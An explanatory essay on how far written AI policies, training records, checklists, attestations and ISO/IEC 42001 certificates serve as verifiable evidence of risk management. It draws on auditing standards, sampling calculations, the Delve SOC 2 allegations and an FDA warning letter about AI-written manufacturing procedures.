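# Whether written policies and training records count as verifiable evidence of AI risk management

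## What are these documents, and what would make them verifiable evidence?

AI risk management is the work an organisation does to find out how its AI systems could cause harm and to make that harm less likely. Very little of this work is visible from outside. A customer, a regulator or a rejected job applicant can't watch a company's staff supervise an AI system, so the company shows them documents such as a policy, a completed checklist, certificates from a staff course or a signed statement that safeguards are in place. People who write about AI governance disagree on how much these documents prove about the system or the people who supervise it.

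### Four kinds of document

A *policy* is a rule an organisation writes for itself. Managers draft it, staff must follow it, and auditors read it to learn what the organisation has committed to. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a fictional firm whose AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy, P-7, forbids the agent from sending an attachment outside the firm unless a signed-in person has first approved a permission that names the recipient and the file.

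A *completed checklist* is a set of questions about a system and the organisation's answers. The team that runs the system usually fills it in, and compliance staff read it. In Singapore's *AI Verify testing framework*, each item lists a desired outcome, the steps towards it and the evidence that validates those steps, and the company marks whether it has completed the steps. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes an online questionnaire that federal departments fill in to get an impact level from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact). Some completed checklists are public. For example, anyone can download the answers that the Treasury Board Secretariat published in 2024 for a staffing project, the Knockri pilot, from the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

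A *training record* lists which staff received instruction on a given subject and when. Employers and course providers write these records, mostly for auditors and regulators. In *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur advises companies on their training duties under the European Union's AI Act. It recommends that they record the type of training, its content and duration, and who took part.

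An *attestation* is a signed statement by an organisation or its assessor, for instance that a control (a measure meant to reduce a risk) is in place. The firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email". This statement becomes an attestation once a manager signs it on a customer's procurement form, and the customer may have no way to check it. It is also broader than the firm's policy, P-7, which excludes emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents at once.

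### What "verifiable" can mean

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines audit evidence as "records, statements of fact or other information" that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. The audit criteria are the requirements that the auditor checks against, and ISO notes that these can include policies.

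If an organisation is required to have a policy on human review, the policy is evidence that it has one. If it is required to follow the policy, the document is the standard its practice is checked against, and the evidence has to come from somewhere else. An organisation that is asked whether it reviews rejections and sends only its review policy has supplied the standard, but no evidence that it does the reviews.

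ISO defines 27 terms in the guide, but not "verifiable." People use the word in at least three senses, and a document can be verifiable in one sense but not in another.

The narrowest check is authenticity. A reader can confirm that the stated issuer issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. Software does this well. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) specifies a format for digital certificates, including educational ones, with a cryptographic proof of who issued them. The web standards body W3C had adopted the format as a standard by May 2025, according to its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). Sporny and colleagues write in their draft that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." If a training company signs a certificate for somebody who never attended the course, the signature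 is still valid.

A more useful sense of "verifiable" is that an auditor can confirm the event happened, for example that the course ran, that a particular employee attended, or that the reviewer opened the application on the day in question. A certificate can't establish that by itself. The auditor needs a record that another person wrote or that exists for another purpose, such as a building's access log. Zhao borrows a further distinction from financial auditing, between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (somebody recorded every event). An auditor checking a policy that applies to "every" case needs evidence of both.

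The most demanding sense of "verifiable" concerns the claim a reader draws from the document, such as that the employee can now do the job. Thomas Loglisci writes in The Regulatory Review's *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* that a training record can confirm that a session took place, who attended and which topics it covered. Loglisci argues that this differs from evidence of "institutional capacity", which depends on how supervisors reinforce the instruction and whether it becomes part of daily work.

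Zhao proposes defining the claim precisely before anyone looks at a document. In Zhao's account, a claim is checkable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the obtainable records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not checkable because it specifies none of these. A claim that meets the conditions can still be undecidable if one of the records is lost.

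### From the policy to the decisions

A hypothetical employer receives several thousand job applications a month and uses software to score them. Applicants who score below a cut-off are rejected automatically, and the employer's policy requires a trained reviewer to check every rejection. Someone who reads the policy and concludes that applicants are treated decently is relying on five claims: the policy exists, staff know it, the reviews take place, the reviews catch errors, and the system's decisions are acceptable. The four kinds of document support some of these claims much better than others.

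| Step | Policy | Training record | Completed checklist | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | Direct evidence | Indirect, if the course covered it | Employer's word | Signatory's word |
| Staff know it | Nothing | Attendance | Employer's word | Signatory's word |
| The reviews take place | Nothing | Nothing | Employer's word | Signatory's word |
| The reviews catch errors | Nothing | Nothing | Employer's word, if an item asks | Signatory's word, if the statement goes that far |
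| The decisions are acceptable | Nothing | Nothing | Employer's word, if an item asks | Signatory's word, if the statement goes that far |

A checklist can be stronger evidence than the employer's word alone if its items call for supporting evidence, as those in AI Verify do. Its value then comes mainly from the attached evidence, since the ticked boxes add little.

**The policy exists.** The policy is the best evidence of its own existence, and a dated version with an approver's name shows what the employer had committed to at a given time. Without it, nobody could call a skipped review a breach. But the policy would be equally good evidence of this step if it sat unread on the company intranet.

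To check whether staff know the policy, an auditor can use the training record to see which reviewers attended a course and when. The auditor can tell whether the course covered this policy only if the employer recorded the content carefully, since a heading like "AI training" could refer to something else entirely. According to interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, workplace AI courses tend to focus mainly on productivity. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, in its 2026 wording, obliges companies to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A training record can therefore be good proof that the employer complied with Article 4 but weak proof that a reviewer knows what to do with a rejected application.

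Neither the policy nor the training record shows whether the reviews take place, and the checklist and the attestation only record somebody's claim that they do. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, draws on conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. In the section *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that employers generally required hiring managers to review the software's scores and select candidates by hand, but that it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the low scorers.

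One of the ICO's case studies closely resembles the invented employer. The software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was instructed in training to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. Every document in such a case could be authentic and accurate. The rule exists, the manager took the course, and a log of the manager's clicks would show a human action for each rejection. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO stresses that it carried out no audit, so its findings can't reliably show how common this is among employers in general. They do show that practice can differ from the documents without anybody lying. An auditor would look for that difference with an operating test, which checks a sample of past cases to see whether staff carried out the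 control.

**The reviews catch errors.** A reviewer can spend time on every file and still fail to correct the software's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people for interview. In some rounds they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which were either neutral or favoured white or non-white candidates to varying degrees. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones, but chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time when the recommendations were biased. In an exploratory analysis, previous experience with hiring or with AI made no difference.

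The candidates were fictional, so 90% is not an estimate for working recruiters. Participants also chose among candidates, whereas the invented employer's reviewers check rejections the software has already made. But a much smaller effect would still matter to applicants, and the employer's policy, class lists and signed statements would be the same whether or not its reviewers were affected.

Wilson and colleagues also found evidence that favours training. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations and resembles exercises in workplace bias courses. Taking it could make them 13% more likely to choose candidates who ran against racial stereotypes about the job. So what staff do before making decisions can change those decisions. But an auditor who has only the attendance list can't tell whether a course had such an effect.

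Review records don't establish that hiring decisions are acceptable, because reviewers look at one application at a time and some faults appear only in the totals. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* covers 4 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 150 employers, all of which used a hiring tool from the same vendor. It reports that such tools increase racial bias and shut the same people out of jobs wherever they apply. An employer could keep perfect files and never see the repeated rejections, because they happen at other companies. A policy that requires reviews also doesn't limit how far rejection rates may differ between groups. Until the employer or a regulator sets that limit, even complete outcome data can't settle whether the decisions are acceptable.

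### Why AI widens the gap

All workplace documents go out of date, but those about AI systems do so faster and less visibly than most. A vendor can update the scoring model, or the employer can change the cut-off, without anyone revising the policy or the attestation. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) makes this point about model cards (structured summaries of an AI model) and similar documents, which describe a system at one point in time and can't detect later changes in its behaviour. The paper attributes this to their purpose, which is to communicate. The Government of Canada requires departments to update their published assessments after changes to what a system does or where they use it, which helps if somebody notices the change. A system built on a language model can also give different answers to the same application, so one satisfactory check is weak evidence about the next case. Agents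 are harder still to verify because they act when no person is present. As Zhao points out, an agent's own log may be the only record of what it did, and the agent often writes the record of a person's approval as well.

### Two positions

One position is that documents are indispensable evidence. Loglisci, in The Regulatory Review, argues that regulators would be far less able to verify compliance without records, and cites US workplace safety rules, which in certain contexts require employers to record who received training, when, and on what subject. If the invented employer had no policy and no list of trained reviewers, an inspector wouldn't know which rule to test or whom to interview.

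The opposing position is that documents mainly show that somebody did the paperwork. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) accordingly proposes a design rule that every control should produce artefacts an auditor can trace, such as system logs and configuration records, and that organisations should not rely on "declarative compliance statements".

The two disagree less than they seem to. Loglisci defends records but also warns that a well-kept file can make an organisation seem more prepared than the file justifies. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* accepts artefacts such as model documentation and evaluation reports, which organisations often write about themselves. They still disagree about how much a document is worth as evidence before anyone has checked it against something else. For the invented employer, the question is whether a policy,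 a class list and a signed statement should make an outsider more confident that a person read the rejected applications, or only that the employer keeps good files.

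## How do auditors test whether a written policy is followed?

Auditors have written rules for deciding how far to rely on a company's own documents as evidence. The most explicit are in *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard covers financial statements and the controls behind them, so it doesn't bind auditors of AI policies. But "a manager approves every payment over $10,000" and "a reviewer checks every rejected application" are the same sort of claim, so an auditor can test them in the same ways.

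### How auditors rank evidence

The PCAOB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, and more evidence can't make up for poor quality. If one manager's signed statement that the reviews take place is weak evidence, forty such statements are not much better. Good evidence must be both reliable and relevant to the claim being tested.

The PCAOB roughly ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies or scans. The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them, for instance if only two administrators can edit a log and the auditor has confirmed this.

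An auditor using the ranking still has to judge the particular source. For the hypothetical employer that automatically rejects low-scoring applicants, the scoring software vendor's usage records rank above a summary by the employer's HR department because the vendor is an outside source. But the vendor wants to keep the employer as a customer, so an auditor would give its records less weight than those of a source with nothing at stake.

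Staff members' answers to an auditor's questions rank low as evidence. Under the PCAOB's rule, asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control is effective, and the rule makes no exception for written answers. A manager's attestation is therefore hard to treat as more than a signed answer until the auditor finds other evidence that supports it.

Relevance is easier to overlook than reliability. A course provider's direct confirmation that a reviewer attended is highly reliable evidence, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer read last month's applications.

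Auditors also have to test the documents a company gives them. If the company produced the information itself, the PCAOB requires auditors to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over these. A newer rule covers electronic documents that the company received from outside and then gave to the auditor. This would include a vendor's bias test or a training certificate that HR forwards as a PDF. The auditor must find out where the document came from and test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that would prevent changes. The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors don't have to be experts in spotting forgeries, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document isn't authentic.

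Outside the United States, many auditors follow International Standard on Auditing 500, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is rewriting. The board's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. The changes include the board's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, a package with a new definition of audit evidence meant to suit digital records.

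The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1051 Sufficient appropriate audit evidence*, whose wording follows the international standard, lets auditors reuse evidence from an earlier audit only after determining whether anything has since changed that affects its relevance. If a vendor has updated its AI scoring model since last year, the auditor can't rely on last year's clean result without checking whether the update affects its relevance.

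ISO's auditing guide, now in a fourth edition from May 2026, is written for people who audit management systems. It mainly covers companies' audits of themselves (first-party audits) and of their suppliers (second-party audits). For certification audits by outside bodies, such as those against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, it refers readers to separate requirements. Knowing which kind of audit produced a document helps a reader place it in the ranking. "We audited our review process and found no problems" is a first-party result, so it is still internal evidence to an outsider, however carefully the company did the work.

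### Four ways to test one policy

Suppose the hypothetical employer's policy requires a trained reviewer to open every application the software rejects and write down why they agree or disagree before anyone notifies the applicant. An auditor can use interviews, inspection, observation and re-performance to test whether staff follow this policy.

Auditors can start with interviews, which take the least effort and help them decide what to examine next. The auditor asks several reviewers, preferably without their manager in the room, to describe what they did with yesterday's rejections. Their assurances that they read everything are weak evidence. But if a reviewer mentions approving the remaining rejections in bulk at the end of the month, the auditor should take that seriously, because the reviewer has little reason to invent it.

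Inspection means reading the records. For one rejected application, the auditor looks for the reviewer's name, the time they opened the file, the reason they gave and the time of the rejection email. How much this proves depends on who or what wrote each entry. A time the reviewer typed in is weak evidence, and a time the mail server recorded is better because reviewers can't edit it. If the email left before anyone opened the file, the auditor has found a breach. If two hundred files contain the same reason in the same words, somebody is probably pasting it in.

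Inspection works less well against a reviewer who goes through the motions, like the manager in the ICO's case study.

In an observation, the auditor watches a reviewer work. PCAOB notes that this evidence covers only the moment of the observation, and that people may work differently when they are watched. The auditor can check for this by comparing the observed reviews with the logged ones. If the reviewer took four minutes per file under observation but the log shows a median of ten seconds for the rest of the month, the evidence conflicts, and PCAOB requires the auditor to resolve the conflict before relying on either source.

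The auditor can also repeat the reviews, which is called re-performance. The auditor, or a recruiter who works for the audit team, takes a sample of rejected applications, applies the employer's criteria and compares the results with the reviewers' decisions. The recruiter shouldn't see the software's scores, because biased recommendations strongly swayed the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Of the four procedures, this one gives the best evidence on whether the reviews catch errors. If the recruiter would have reversed 8 of 50 rejections and the reviewers reversed none, the reviews probably catch few errors, even if every one took place.

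Re-performance needs criteria that two people would apply in the same way. If the policy only tells reviewers to reject "unsuitable" candidates, the recruiter's 8 disagreements could be differences of opinion. The auditor would then report that the policy is too vague to test, which the employer also needs to know. Repeating the software's part of the decision also requires the employer to have kept the application and the exact version of the model that scored it.

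### Design tests and operating tests

An auditor can use these procedures in an operating test or a design test. A design test checks whether a control would work if staff carried it out as written.

An auditor can do much of a design test without examining past cases. Suppose the hypothetical employer rejects 3,000 applicants a month and gives one reviewer 40 hours a month to check them. That leaves 48 seconds per application, with no breaks. The policy fails the test if it expects the reviewer to read a two-page résumé and a cover letter and write a reason in that time. It would also fail if the software emailed rejections before the review, if reviewers saw only the score, or if they couldn't overturn a rejection. There is little point in testing whether staff followed a control that couldn't have worked.

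The best-known use of this distinction is in SOC 2 reports, which software companies commission to reassure business customers about their security. An independent accounting firm writes the report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type I report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of the company's controls on one date, so a report dated 30 June doesn't show whether anyone carried out the controls in July. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls operated over a period, usually several months.

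Even a clean Type II report covers only the controls on its list, and the company has a large say in what goes on that list. All SOC 2 reports cover security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor of hiring software could therefore have a clean Type II report that doesn't cover human review of rejections. To check whether a control was tested, a customer has to read the pages that list each control with the auditor's test and result, because the opinion at the front doesn't include those details.

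Auditors can't test whether a control operated if nothing triggered it during the audit period. If a policy describes what staff should do when the AI system malfunctions, for example, and the system didn't malfunction, the auditor has no cases to sample. The auditor should report the control as "not tested", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a pass.

### What a clean sample proves

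Auditors won't re-read all 3,000 applications. ISO explained in the 2018 edition of its auditing guide that audits generally rely on samples because auditors have limited time and resources, and that sampling affects how much confidence the conclusions deserve. For a simple yes-or-no control, auditors can calculate that level of confidence.

Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the month's 3,000 rejections at random and finds a proper review behind every one. Call the true share of skipped reviews *p*. The chance that one random case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

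(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If reviewers had skipped more than 11.3% of the rejections, a random sample of 25 would have included at least one skipped case more than 95% of the time. The sample included none, so the auditor treats 11.3% as the upper bound on the share skipped, at 95% confidence.

| Cases tested, all clean | Upper bound on the exception rate | Skipped reviews this still allows, out of 3,000 |
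|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 780 |
| 25 | 11.3% | about 340 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 150 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 90 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 30 |

The upper bound on the rate of missing reviews is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases sampled, so halving it requires twice as many cases. The true rate could be zero, since the bound isn't an estimate of how many reviews were missing. But small samples often fail to detect moderate failure rates. If reviewers skip 5% of cases, a sample of 25 will still contain no skipped reviews 28% of the time.

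If auditors find one skipped review among the 25, the upper bound on the rate of skipped reviews rises from 11.3% to 17.6%. Managers tend to dismiss such a case as a one-off, and it may be one, but auditors can't establish that from the sample.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and in an audit of an AI policy any of them can fail.

The formula applies only if the auditor chooses the cases at random. It doesn't apply if the HR manager picks the 25 files, or if the auditor picks cases that seem likely to be failures, such as the shortest reviews or those from late on Friday. Picking cases this way is often better for finding failures, but the PCAOB warns that results from hand-picked items can't be projected to the rest.

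The auditor must also draw the sample from a complete list of rejections. If the sample comes from the employer's log of completed reviews, every case in it will have been reviewed, so the test will find no missed reviews even if reviewers skipped half the rejections. Ideally, the list should be one that the reviewers don't keep, such as the mail server's record of rejection emails.

The test assumes that the auditor can recognise an exception. If the file looks the same whether the reviewer read carefully or glanced for ten seconds, 25 clean cases show only that 25 files contain the right entries, and the 11.3% bound applies only to missing entries. I expect this to be the assumption that fails for most written policies on human oversight.

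The formula also assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. For 3,000 rejections, this makes the bound slightly too cautious. For a control that happens four times a year, such as a quarterly bias review, the auditor should check all four. The result applies only to the period the sample came from.

The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item instead of a sample in some cases, including when they can automate the test, and AI systems often produce records that make this possible. A short script could check all 3,000 rejections for a review entry that predates the email, and list how long each file was open. The auditor could then limit re-performance, which is more labour-intensive, to a sample of 60. The automated checks are only as reliable as the log, so some organisations use tamper-evident logs, which reveal later edits.

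### The allegations against Delve

The system of reports and certificates works only if somebody does the testing. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar audits, of producing reports without that testing. Delve reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

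According to the Inc. reporter Sherry in *The Delve Scandal*, the accusations appeared on 18 March under the name Deepdelver. In *Delve*, Deepdelver (2026) claims to work for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with people at others. Much of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet that had been open to the public and linked to clients' draft audit reports.

Deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and found the same sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" in 493 of them. This isn't the strongest evidence in the post, because the sentence is in the section where a company describes its own system, and Deepdelver accepts that other compliance platforms help clients draft that section. Using a shared template there is lazy and may make the description inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the auditor did nothing.

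The auditor's own section is more damaging. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and according to Deepdelver the tests and conclusions were identical in all of them. In each, the auditor reported being unable to test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff during the period. Each of these is believable for one small company over three months, but very hard to believe for all 259. One of the four controls was having cybersecurity insurance, which an auditor can test by reading the contract. The stated reason for not testing it was that no cyber incidents had occurred.

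Deepdelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict, tests and results, even though the clients had not yet supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. If that is right, somebody wrote the conclusions before the evidence arrived, so the conclusions could not have depended on it.

Deepdelver also alleges that Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, along with ten default risks for the risk assessment. Delve allegedly marked training as complete for some employees at the writer's company who had never started the process, using the same standard text for each person. An auditor might have quickly discovered this by asking two of these employees what the course was about.

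Deepdelver's company also adopted Delve's standard policies, knowing they were inaccurate. When customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI tool used those policies to fill in about 70% of the answers. Its answers described a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's systems) that nobody had carried out. Each answer drawn from the policies looked like separate confirmation, even though the policies themselves were untested. Some customers never read the report, but others asked for the underlying evidence, and the company lost several deals while it was stuck in their reviews.

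Delve denies the allegations, and Corporate Compliance Insights notes that they are still unproven. In December 2025, an email to clients made similar accusations. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that the email was AI-generated and its claims were false, that the exposed reports were drafts, and that the clients' audit reports were valid. *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that, after the March post, the company said its templates for documents such as board minutes were meant only as starting points. Delve offered all active customers free re-audits and said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards. Kaushik also apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard.

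The writer is anonymous and has an interest in blaming Delve, because they have admitted that their own company misled customers. But much of the case rests on files that other people can examine. To test the defence that the reports were only drafts, Deepdelver compared several drafts with the final versions and found no difference in the text apart from the auditor's signature. Anyone with both files can repeat that comparison. The claims about what happened inside the writer's company, including those about training records, are harder to check.

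The Tech reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, has since dropped it. Delve is a defendant in *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, a federal lawsuit that ComplianceHub lists among five over a data breach at Mercor, which hires contractors to train AI systems. The suit also names Berrie AI, whose compliance Delve had reportedly certified. Being named in a lawsuit doesn't establish that Delve did anything wrong, and a case about a data breach may never settle whether the audit reports were genuine.

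Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* quotes a notice in which the AICPA responds to allegations against a compliance vendor, without naming it, and promises action against members found to have broken professional standards. Accounting firms in the United States check each other's work through peer review, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new instructions for the reviewers. If a firm's SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, they don't meet professional standards. The AICPA also tells reviewers that reading one file is often not enough. When they see signs of elevated risk, they may select several engagements, often about five from different partners, and compare them with each other and with earlier years.

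This change is sensible because the fault Deepdelver describes is very hard to see in a single SOC 2 report. A customer sees a plausible list of tests but cannot tell that 258 other companies got the same list. However, Lema, itself a vendor, points out that a new accounting firm can sell reports for a while before its first peer review.

### When AI writes the procedures

A company that adopts a template can have a policy that none of its staff wrote. If it uses an AI system instead, the policy can be one that none of them has even read, yet tailored closely enough to the company to look carefully thought out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encountered a case of this at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, which it inspected in October 2025.

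The owner of a drug maker told FDA inspectors that the firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA rules. In a warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA told the firm that it had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance, and that it had broken the federal rule on the duties of a drug maker's quality unit by not doing so. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA has cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its manufacturing obligations.

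The inspectors also found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. The owner replied that she hadn't known about the requirement because, in the FDA's retelling, the AI agent "never told you it was required". An auditor who only compared the staff's work with the written procedures could have missed this, because skipping a step that the AI left out of the procedures doesn't violate them. The auditor therefore has to check the procedures against the law before checking whether staff follow them.

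The firm had many problems besides AI. The inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It had also accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis without checking, at suitable intervals, that the suppliers' tests were reliable. An auditor would rank those certificates fairly high as evidence because they came from outside the firm, but the FDA still wanted someone to check them. The agency called the firm's response to the inspection inadequate because it included neither supporting documents nor adequate evidence of corrective action.

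The letter doesn't forbid AI-written procedures, and a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) made the same point about the agency's general attitude to AI. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent writes. That review produces another signature, which an auditor has to test in the same way as the hypothetical employer's reviews. The auditor could compare the AI's draft with the approved version to see whether the reviewer changed anything, check how long the reviewer had the document, and ask the reviewer to explain why a particular step is there.

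## What does an AI management certificate say about the AI system?

Most customers can't interview a supplier's staff or re-read the applications its software rejected, so they ask which framework the supplier uses to manage AI risk and whether it holds a certificate. The supplier might name the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Only ISO/IEC 42001 has an internationally accepted certificate. To issue one, a certifier examines the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work. Customers can easily mistake the certificate for one that covers the AI system itself.

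### What the NIST framework covers

NIST divides its framework into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability; Map covers what a system is for and whom it could affect; Measure covers testing and monitoring; and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. Each function is a list of numbered outcomes, and the organisation chooses how to reach them.

Under Govern 2.2, staff and partners should receive training in AI risk management that enables them to do their jobs in line with the organisation's policies. A training record shows only that they received the training. Under Map 3.4, the organisation should go further and define, assess and document its processes for making operators proficient with the system.

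The Measure function deals with the AI system itself. Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document where those results may not apply (Measure 2.5). Once the system is in use, the organisation should monitor its behaviour (2.4). It should also evaluate fairness and bias (2.11), check whether its tests are effective (2.13), and document any risks it can't measure (1.1). Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who weren't front-line developers of the system, although they can be the organisation's own employees. If a hiring software vendor had results for all of these, it would have far better evidence about its model than a policy could provide.

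Measure 2.6 requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself under Map 1.5. Two vendors whose systems fail equally often could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and both could be following the framework.

Nobody has to check whether a company follows the NIST framework. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, notes that the framework lacks an internationally accepted certification. NIST describes its Playbook of suggested actions as voluntary and "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations can use as much or as little of it as they like. A company that writes "we align with the NIST framework" on a procurement form may have run every test in the Measure function or only written a policy. To find out, the customer has to ask which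 outcomes the company means and request the results.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, but as requirements that an auditor can check. Four clauses matter most for policies and training records. Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish an AI policy. Under clause 7.2, people whose work affects how the organisation performs on AI must be competent through education, training or experience, and the organisation must have evidence of this. Clause 7.3 requires these people to be aware of the policy and of their own part in carrying it out. Clause 7.5.3 requires the organisation to keep its documents available, protect them and control changes to them.

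These clauses would improve the hypothetical employer's records. An auditor could find out which version of the review policy applied in March and why the employer considered a particular reviewer competent. But none of the clauses limits how often the software may be wrong.

The standard also has an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data, impact assessments and the life cycle of AI systems. NIST has published a table that matches its outcomes to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A few rows show where the standard covers the AI system itself and where it covers only the organisation.

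| NIST outcome | What the organisation should do | Closest parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.2 | Train staff and partners in AI risk management | Competence |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system's behaviour in production | Monitoring and measurement; system operation; event logs |
| Measure 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable | Verification and validation; deployment; technical documentation; information for users |
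| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society |

The last row matters most for a hiring tool. NIST matches the evaluation of bias to the standard's provisions on impact assessment, not to those on verification and validation, which cover testing. An impact assessment documents whom a system could harm and how. It can draw on test results, but a team could also write one from discussion alone. A vendor can test for bias as part of validation, and a vendor of hiring software would find it hard to justify not doing so. Still, a customer can't infer from the certificate alone that the vendor measured rejection rates by sex or ethnicity.

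### How a company gets certified

*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes the procedure from the certifier's side. Tamura and Sigman both work for Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, so they know the process well but have an interest in promoting it.

The company first decides which AI systems and activities the certificate will cover. It then writes its policies, assesses the risks and impacts of those systems, and uses the results to decide which of the 38 controls to implement. It records these choices in a document called the statement of applicability.

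In Stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditors read the policies, the assessment methods and the statement of applicability, and meet the people responsible. This stage is close to a design test of the management system. The auditors point out areas of concern, and the company typically has 4 to 12 weeks to fix them before Stage 2. If more than six months pass before Stage 2, the company may have to repeat Stage 1.

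Stage 2 is closer to an operating test, because the auditors check whether the company carries out what it wrote down. They review more documents, interview staff and watch how they work. Tamura estimates that this stage takes three to more than nine days, and Sigman says one to three weeks. The company gets its certificate once it has dealt with any failures to meet the standard.

Neither Tamura nor Sigman describes auditors feeding test cases into the AI system. If the vendor of the scoring software tests its model for bias, the auditors can read the procedure, look up the latest result and ask what managers did about it. That would give them good evidence that the vendor tests its model, and perhaps some evidence about the model itself. The customer sees only the certificate and doesn't learn the result.

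The certificate lasts three years, after which the company needs a full recertification audit. The auditors return after one year and again after two for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the first audit and usually covers only a sample of the controls. A vendor that updates its scoring model every month would release 36 versions in those three years, while the auditors would visit for the initial certification and twice more. On each visit, they could check that the vendor has a procedure for testing updates and follows it, but only the vendor's own tests could show whether a particular version was any good.

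### Who checks the certifier?

A certificate can also come from a firm whose work nobody has checked. According to Sigman, one organisation claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was released. To issue an *accredited* certificate, an audit firm must satisfy an accreditation body, which reviews the firm's methods and the competence of its audit teams and watches it carry out an audit. The accreditation body repeats this every year.

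Two standards set the rules for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021 covers management system audits in general and sets the three-year cycle. ISO/IEC 42006, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists among the AI standards of 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

Watching an audit is a sensible check, because an observer would notice if the auditors did no testing. Deepdelver alleged this fault in the reports from Delve's platform. But even an accredited certificate is only indirect evidence about the AI system, because the accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks how the company manages AI, and the company checks the AI.

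### How to read a scope statement

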